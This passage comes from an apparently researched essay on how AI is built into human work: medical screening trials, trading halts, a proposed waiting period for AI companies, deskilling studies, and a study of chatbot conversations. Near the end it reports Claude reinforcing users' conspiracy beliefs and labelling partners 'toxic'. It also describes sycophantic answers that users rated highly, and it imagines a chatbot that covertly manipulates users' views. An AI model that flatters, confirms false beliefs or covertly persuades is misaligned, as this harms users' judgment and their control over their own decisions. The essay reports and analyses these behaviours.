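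The result depends on firms expecting to pay the fine. If inspectors catch only one adopter in four, the fine must exceed 4. Tight coupling may be especially hard to detect, since a hospital's purchase records show that it owns the program but not whether the doctor looked at the scan first.

The regulator must also be able to penalize both firms. If B is abroad and only A faces the penalty, B adopts and earns 3 while A holds back and earns nothing. A would have earned 1 without the rule, so it has reason to lobby for repeal. Enforcement also costs money, and a successful rule raises the firms' combined profit by only 2.

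Firms that compete year after year may not need a regulator to keep them from adopting. If each can see what the other does and threatens to adopt permanently once the other does, holding back pays as long as they value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's.

The game assumes that firms lose when everyone adopts, which might not be true. If tight coupling improved the firms' work so much that both earned 3 by adopting, they would have no reason to want a penalty. The game also leaves out customers. An agreement to hold back could raise both hospitals' profits while denying patients a better service, so a regulator would also need to know how it affects patients.

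### Predictions that help themselves come true

Nobody knows the real payoffs years in advance, so forecasters rely heavily on history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society reflect different readings of history more than disagreements about technical facts. Among those who expect a transformation, strong believers call it inevitable and weak believers call it likely. Weak skeptics dispute the predicted pace of change, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-term predictions.

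Fisher and Severini trace these disagreements to three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead people can predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, sees exponential growth throughout history, while his critic Theodore Modis thinks such growth eventually levels off in an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so both can cite the same data. Modis's method can also fail. In 2005 he predicted that internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but the US figure has since reached about 92 percent.

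Fisher and Severini base their conclusion on an interpretation of prominent writers, but technical evidence may matter more than they allow. After AI's mathematical results in 2026, it is hard to deny that machines can do original intellectual work, whether or not one calls it intelligence. But the choice of precedents still matters in the dispute over integration, because people will expect technology to follow its own path if they start from aluminum and encryption, but to leave them a choice if they start from the Aztec wheel and solar power.

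They also warn that belief in inevitability can reinforce itself. Companies and states that expect human-level AI want to be first to build it, so they invest more and pressure their rivals. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who similarly write that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

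In the two-firm game, a firm's beliefs about its rival make no difference, because adopting earns more whatever the rival does. But suppose a firm adopting alone earned 1.5 instead of 3. Each firm would then prefer to do whatever its rival did, and would hold back as long as it thought the chance of its rival adopting was below one in three. A consultant who convinced both firms that adoption was inevitable would make it happen. Credible promises to hold back could prevent it, even with no penalty for breaking them.

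Drago finds it telling that Barnett and colleagues recruit engineers to bring about a future they call inevitable. He compares them to Marx, who considered revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to encourage it. Recruiting is consistent with inevitability if the recruits only make automation arrive sooner, and Barnett and colleagues do describe the choice as hastening it or waiting for others to act. But whoever hastens it would still be responsible for the timing, and a faster transition gives society less time to prepare, as *Water Above the Ocean* points out.

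Dafoe takes determinism seriously for a different reason. He told 80,000 Hours that people who want to influence history need a realistic idea of what is possible, or they will waste their effort where the system will fully offset it. In the original game, if a campaign persuaded only one firm to hold back, that firm would lose its entire profit and its rival's profit would triple. The campaign would do more good by winning a rule that applied to both firms.

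## What designers and institutions can choose

A rule that binds both firms has to specify something an inspector can check, and "tight coupling" is too vague to check. Six more specific settings largely determine how tightly a joint system is coupled. The table gives a loose and a tight choice for each, using the program that reads scans as the example.

| Setting | Looser choice | Tighter choice |
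|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The doctor opens a scan and then starts the program | The program sorts the scans and starts each report |
| What happens if the human is silent | The report waits | The report goes out |
| How fast it runs | The doctor calls up the next scan | The next scan appears automatically |
| What it remembers | Nothing once the doctor closes the scan | Every correction the doctor has made |
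| Whether the human judges before seeing the AI's answer | The doctor records an opinion, then sees the marks | The marks appear with the image |
| How easily one can leave | The doctor can switch the program off | The hospital can't read scans without it |

A doctor can form an opinion before seeing the program's, even if the program runs first. For example, the program might sort the morning's scans before the doctor arrives but hide its marks on each scan until the doctor has written down an opinion.

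What a system does when nobody responds matters more as systems get faster, because people have less time to object. When the coding agent has automatic approval, silence counts as consent. Some medical programs don't wait for a specialist to check their results. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial of one such program, which screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It caught 87.2 percent of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7 percent of those who didn't.

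Gutoreva and colleagues blame the loss of skills on delegation without clear boundaries, more than on delegation itself. They would require AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "time-outs" to make people pause before they act on a first impression. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and some have built them into AI systems so that users have to think before accepting a suggestion.

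Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three "forcing" designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that added the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In the ordinary designs, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

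| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers. But people without AI did much better on the same questions, so forcing restored less than half of the accuracy that people lost by using the AI.

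Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when its advice was good, people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if the advice appeared at once and about 67 percent under forcing. This small difference may be due to chance, but people who learn to resist bad advice could well resist some good advice too.

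Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), though the difference in keenness could be chance. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca says people disliked the interruptions. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva says in the same article that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, while professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept them.

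Users' preferences are a poor guide to which design works. In the meal experiment, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort, but users thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a key step changed. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or worse. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could easily choose the less effective one.

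The benefits also vary with the user and the task. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, forcing clearly improved choices only among people who enjoy hard thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence and three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

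Most of these experiments involved single decisions, so they are more relevant to the doctor than to the novelist, who may exchange hundreds of messages with her chatbot. *AI Watchdog* found no test of forcing as a defense against manipulation in long conversations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests milder measures that could suit a chatbot, such as requiring an extra click at important moments or removing the typing indicator that makes the program seem human.

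### Dividing the mammograms

A hospital can also choose which images get a second look. In Sweden's breast cancer screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that routine or to one in which an AI program helped divide the work. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the AI-supported routine:

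1. The program gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads each mammogram that scores 1 to 9. Two read each one that scores 10, which is about a tenth of the total.
3. Radiologists can see the score, but they first read the image without the program's marks. If the score is 8 or higher, they then read it again with the marks.
4. Radiologists call back the women with the highest 1 percent of scores for more tests, unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

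The program acts first, but no result goes out without a radiologist, who looks at every image before any marks appear. The radiologist's opinion still isn't fully independent, because a radiologist who knows that an image scored 2 may look at it less carefully.

The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, and in Sánchez's review, which gives the detection rates. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women it clears.

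| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported routine found more cancers while cutting the number of readings by 44 percent. The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would come to light between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20 percent. They estimated a decrease of 12 percent, with a plausible range from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The routine narrowly met the researchers' limit, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces these cancers. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is safer as a description of the routine's higher sensitivity.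 Sánchez adds that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

MASAI tested the whole routine at once, so it can't show how much each setting contributed. Hiding the marks during the first reading may have helped a lot or not at all.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, instead used AI as an independent third reader and didn't show its results to the radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that one radiologist with AI, and even AI alone, performed on par with two radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that detection with AI rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings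 in Denmark. In Germany, the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither comparison was a randomized trial.

These results suggest that integration can take more than one form. Screening programs in similar countries, and even within Sweden, got good results from arrangements that differ in who reads first and who knows the AI's assessment. Costs may still push them toward the same arrangement, possibly AI alone, which needs the fewest radiologists. For now, Jessie Gommers, lead author on the final MASAI analysis, presents the AI as a way to ease radiologists' workloads and free them for other tasks, AJMC reports.

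### Five seconds in Chicago

Stock market regulators had to make similar choices about far faster systems. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The trading programs involved were much simpler than today's AI, but the "flash crash" led regulators to restore slack to a system that had become too fast for people.

The staff of the two main US market regulators published a reconstruction that September. A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised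 the volume, so the company's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Most individual shares had no comparable automatic pause. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later canceled these trades. US prosecutors accused a British trader of contributing to the crash with fake orders.

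Within weeks, the regulators approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013, exchanges began to replace this rule with price bands, which normally prevent a large company's shares from trading more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in those shares stops for five minutes. A separate rule stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

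These rules changed the speed of the system and its default. If nobody intervenes during a violent price move, trading now stops instead of continuing. A five-second pause is too short for anyone to work out what is going wrong, so it mainly gives other orders time to arrive. A five-minute pause gives a trader time to check the news and switch off a faulty program. Because the rules apply only when prices move sharply, the programs can run at full speed for the rest of the day.

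### A speed limit for AI companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants much more slack in the process by which AI models help build their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on November 30, proposes a law with five elements, including outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and a waiting period. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, and the law would cover only companies at the frontier, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

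AI companies have used models for years to write code and filter data for the next model, and Amodei doesn't want to end this practice. The wait is meant to prevent models from building their successors, and those successors from building theirs, without people taking part or understanding the process. He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of companies and governments. But he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

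The wait would probably gain only a few months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modeled a wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, which he considers a generous assumption. In his model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, roughly the length of a single waiting period, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China.

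Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment, and has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's model suggests that a 14-day wait, if maintained, would delay automated AI research by about two weeks, and postponing the training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days inadequate almost beyond words.

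The commitment is also hard to check. Everyone can see when an exchange stops trading, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. A law could bring in outside inspectors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is worth trying but warns, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that tests and audits may have no real force. He wants Anthropic to explain how to give them force.

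### Weapons and brain data

Governments also decide when people exercise judgment over the use of a weapon. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so a commander can exercise judgment in advance by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on and what it may attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

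The general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specific to these weapons is in force. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, in a forum where a single country can block a decision. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks in New York, with Russia among those opposed, but the vote doesn't require any country to limit its weapons. Each military can therefore largely decide how long before an attack a person makes the final decision.

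A supplier can try to impose a stricter limit. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In June, Dawn (2026) reported that the government had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist, due to take effect later in the year. By then, the dispute was showing signs of easing.

Lawmakers regulating devices that read the brain have concentrated on the data these systems keep. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought a headset that records electrical activity through the scalp, and complained about how its American maker, Emotiv, stored and used his data. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data. In 2024, Colorado and California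 added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect.

UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, discourages nonmedical use by children, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. In Hyperdimensional, Ball also calls for stronger protection for data about what goes on in people's minds, and asks what a subpoena or warrant should cover once such data is common.

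These protections are better suited to a headset that records its user than to an assistant that influences its user. Deletion may also come too late, because erasing someone's brain data doesn't remove what a company's model has already learned from it.

### Rivals and slow rules

Many people expect competition to erode such limits. Anthropic's refusal to supply the military shows how that could happen, since a government that can't buy what it wants from one company can punish it and turn to another. The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days it wants for everyone also fits the two-firm game, in which a firm that holds back alone loses to its rival. Amodei does not consider self-regulation a complete solution.

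States compete too. After Amodei's first essay in September, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Trading halts have lasted because they apply to all US stock exchanges, so a trader who dislikes a pause can't avoid it by moving an order to another US exchange. Swedish screening clinics belong to a public program and face less competition than AI companies. Their new routine also saves labor, so they have little reason to abandon it. Competition most threatens a limit when the limit burdens those it covers and some of their competitors are exempt. A waiting period in US law would face both problems.

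Companies can also compete on caution. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He gives no other evidence, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce. Opinions have also changed faster than some critics expected. In June, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, a skeptic named Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and said that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, would never slow down. Musk supported Amodei's call three months later, although that support requires little of him until a rule takes effect.

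Rules may also arrive too late. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The weapons talks, for example, have produced no treaty in 12 years. But regulators introduced the first new trading halts within weeks of the flash crash, and Chile protected brain data before brain implants were on general sale.

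Even when lawmakers act quickly, the evidence can take years to arrive. MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026, when the AI software it had tested was several years old. Rules about settings should stay useful longer than rules about particular programs. A five-minute pause works the same way whatever software the traders use, and a hospital can keep hiding the marks during the first reading even if it replaces the program that makes them.

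### What friction costs

Slowing a system down can do harm. A ship may have only seconds to fire at an incoming missile, and the crew could die if a person had to approve each shot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two pacing essays, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If faster AI development leads to faster cures, some people will die because of a delay. His waiting period limits this harm by restricting only the use of a model to build better models, so doctors and medical researchers could still use the newest one.

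In the meal experiment, forcing people to think first raised their accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and, by the subtraction above, lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. As a rough estimate, if those effects stayed the same, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. If the AI was wrong once in 20 answers, people would get nearly four fewer answers right in every hundred. A hospital might accept that only if following bad advice did at least five times as much harm as ignoring good advice. Forcing everyone to think first therefore becomes harder to justify as AI improves, unless the remaining errors are very serious.

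Designers can limit the drawbacks of friction by adding it only where it is most useful. The MASAI trial kept the second radiologist only for the riskiest tenth of mammograms, and the final results showed no sign of harm. But a badly chosen rule can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7 percent. It closed the markets twice in four days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator then suspended it.

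### Who chooses the settings

The people who choose a design rarely bear its consequences. Software companies and hospitals decide when a program marks a scan, but a missed tumor harms the patient. Civilians near a battlefield have no say in how much time passes between a commander's last exercise of judgment and an attack. Only Anthropic can change its 14-day wait, which affects people everywhere.

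Letting users choose wouldn't fully solve the problem. People in the forcing experiments rated designs and questions higher when they protected them less, and a woman who comes for a mammogram has no practical way to judge how many radiologists should read it. The designers of MASAI made that choice for the women, and as far as the trial can show, they chose well. Users may most need a way to refuse and an independent check on whoever chooses for them.

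Ball worries most about whether people will be able to refuse the merge. He doubts that markets alone would let them, so he expects they will eventually need government protection. Yet he is deeply skeptical of regulating early, because heavily regulated parts of society tend to offer the fewest options and are the hardest to change. Waiting can also limit people's options and make change harder, since employers and schools may have reorganized themselves around people who have merged by the time the need for protection is obvious.

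Breast screening shows how an option to refuse AI can work. Women who didn't want to take part in the MASAI trial received the standard reading by two radiologists. In the trial's interim results, standard reading took about 2.1 readings per woman, compared with 1.2 with AI support. If a region adopts AI for everyone else, each woman who refuses it will need about one extra reading. A public program can easily afford that while few women refuse, but a clinic that competes on price has little reason to offer the option unless a law or an insurer requires it.

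## What happens to human agency inside a joint system

A woman who refuses AI in breast screening needs radiologists who can still read a mammogram without it, so her choice depends on what years of working with AI have done to them. Human agency is people's capacity to form their own judgments, act on them and change course. Inside a joint system, it has three parts that can come apart:

- Competence: can the person still do the work alone?
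- Authorship: would the person stand by the judgment after thinking it over and learning what influenced it?
- Exit: can the person leave the system at a bearable cost?

A radiologist who has become worse at reading scans without an AI program may still consider each of the program's marks carefully, while a more skilled colleague with a long queue may accept every mark without thinking. Neither can easily avoid using the program if every hospital nearby requires it.

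### From writing to a speech implant

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. The king had a point, since few people today can recite an epic poem. But a writer can reread a page, notice that the argument fails and change it, so writing can weaken memory while strengthening authorship. Hardly anyone could keep an office job without writing, but this dependence rarely bothers people because no company can withdraw writing or change how it works.

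To find out whether a tool has reduced someone's competence, we have to compare their competence now with what it would be if they had never used the tool. A short-sighted driver can't drive safely without spectacles, but the spectacles didn't cause the short sight. Giving up spectacles would also leave the driver worse off, but the driver can easily switch opticians, and spectacles don't influence where the driver wants to go.

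With satellite navigation, the driver chooses the destination and the program chooses the route. Someone who has followed directions for years may never have learned the city, and would need a map if the service failed. On reflection, most drivers would probably be happy to have left the route to the program. They might be less happy if they learned that it sent them past shops that had paid for the traffic.

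The hardest case for this division is a paralyzed person who speaks through an implant, like the man with ALS who uses the one from the University of California, Davis. He can't speak clearly without it and might lose his job if he gave it up. If we judged agency only by what people can do without a system and how easily they can leave it, he would have less than almost any chatbot user. That is absurd, because the implant lets him tell people what he thinks. The sentence is his if the implant produces the words he is trying to say. A decoder that finished his sentences might be faster, but he would need an easy way to reject fluent phrases he didn't mean.

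Adding the three parts into a score would therefore be a mistake, especially since none of them measures what a person gains from a tool. Low competence and difficulty giving up the tool are mainly risks. They do harm when the tool fails, or when whoever controls it changes it or uses it for other purposes.

### Doctors who got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a program in late 2021. After that, the program was on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

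The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the program arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The drop could have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Detection rates also fell most at the two centers where they had been highest, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. That difference may be due to chance. If it is real, either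 the doctors had become less attentive even with the AI's help, or the patients or the workload had changed. Sánchez reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills this way.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across, a less established measure than adenoma detection.

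| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The trial can't rule out a smaller loss, since the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring.

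Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may look less carefully when they are used to help and recover once they know they won't get any, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill. But if a woman refuses AI, her radiologists would be in the same situation as the Polish doctors, because they would read her images in between hundreds of AI-supported ones. A hospital that wants to protect her choice should measure how well its radiologists read without AI under those conditions.

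### People who are still learning

A beginner who relies on AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor could lose. In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

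InfoQ (2026) reported that the programmers with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster.

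Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people who had the assistant and found six ways of using it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
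| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and only one group finished faster than they did. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show what happens to someone who works with AI for years. It also used GPT-4o, which is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning, because the user doesn't have to think of a question.

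*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and on the last three problems those who had used AI got 71 percent right, compared with 77 percent for the others. An earlier experiment found a much larger gap, but it probably excluded more weak participants from the group without AI.

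About 61 percent of the participants with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group got 65 percent of the final problems right and skipped 13 percent, while people who never had AI skipped 7 percent. Participants who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Nobody earned more for a right answer, and the test came minutes after the AI was taken away, so annoyance at losing it may explain part of the effect.

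*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People who were struggling probably asked more often, which would explain some of that difference even if the help had no effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower progress among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite contests that test people without AI. Such contests may select for people who use AI to practice more effectively rather than to practice less.

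The experiments support the narrow claim that beginners who take finished answers tend to learn less than beginners who have to work something out, but none of this evidence proves that AI is eroding skills across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning but only in small groups, while companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't show what any of them learned.

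### Accepting an answer without examining it

A person who can answer a question may still let a machine answer it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. They tested 1,372 people in three experiments with puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

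People with access to an AI did better than people without it when its answers were right, and worse when its answers were wrong. This result is good evidence that many of them relied on the AI instead of checking, since most could have checked a suggested price by adding it up. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim, reported by Wharton Executive Education (2026), that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. People may examine a mortgage offer more carefully than a puzzle about the price of a bat.

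Accepting an answer without examining it also doesn't always mean losing authorship of the decision. Someone who accepts a calculator's result without checking it would usually stand by that decision on reflection. A surgeon whose robotic display shows otherwise invisible boundaries may fully endorse a judgment that no surgeon could form alone. Authorship is in doubt when people would reject an answer, or the way they came to accept it, if they thought about it. Puzzles with one right answer are a poor test of this because people's values hardly enter into them.

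### When users say "it wasn't me"

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for loss of human agency in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They used Claude models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem was distortion of beliefs, in about one conversation in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who suspected that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them.

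Distorted judgments and actions often concerned relationships. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Some users regretted these messages, writing "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Their regret is close to a direct test of whether the actions were their own, because the users themselves rejected what they had done. Sharma and colleagues found evidence that users had acted against their values in about one conversation in 5,600 and had adopted false beliefs in about one in 2,100.

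The true rates could be higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough, because although more than 95 percent fell within one level of a human rater's, the scale has only four levels. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. A company could therefore find almost no problem in its programmers' work conversations even if some of them were losing authorship in their personal lives.

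Conversations that put users' authorship at risk, meaning those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed regret, but they stayed high when users had come to believe something false, presumably because those users hadn't noticed the influence. In a separate test, Anthropic's own preference model, which predicts the responses people will favor and helps train Claude, didn't reliably discourage such responses.

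Between late 2024 and late 2025, these patterns became more common in conversations that users chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed or different people started leaving ratings. They also worry that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work expresses their members' values less well. That would be an early step toward the society-wide loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

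### Hidden and open persuasion

An AI could also influence people on purpose. Suppose one chatbot covertly argues against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic comes up and moves their opinions slightly over several weeks. Another argues openly and moves opinions much further in a single conversation.

The covert chatbot changes opinions less than the open one, but it is the greater threat to people's authorship of their opinions. Someone who changes their mind after an open argument knows who was arguing and can look for a reply. If they still agree a month later, the new opinion is as much theirs as one they got from a book. People influenced by the covert chatbot have had no chance to consider where their change of opinion came from.

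Most people hear many opinions on economic policy besides a chatbot's, but a user who asks a chatbot every night whether a partner is lying may hear no one else's. Sharma and colleagues found that users often sought distorting answers themselves and built on each confirmation, so a chatbot may do more harm by agreeing with people than by secretly arguing with them.

### Leaving an assistant or a companion

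The evidence on exit is the weakest of the three, because researchers have mostly asked how much people use and value AI and have seldom watched them try to stop. The programmers who declined to work without AI and the OpenAI researchers who would give up 40 percent of their headcount to keep their agents clearly valued these tools. But people can value a tool highly without losing agency, as most do with their refrigerators.

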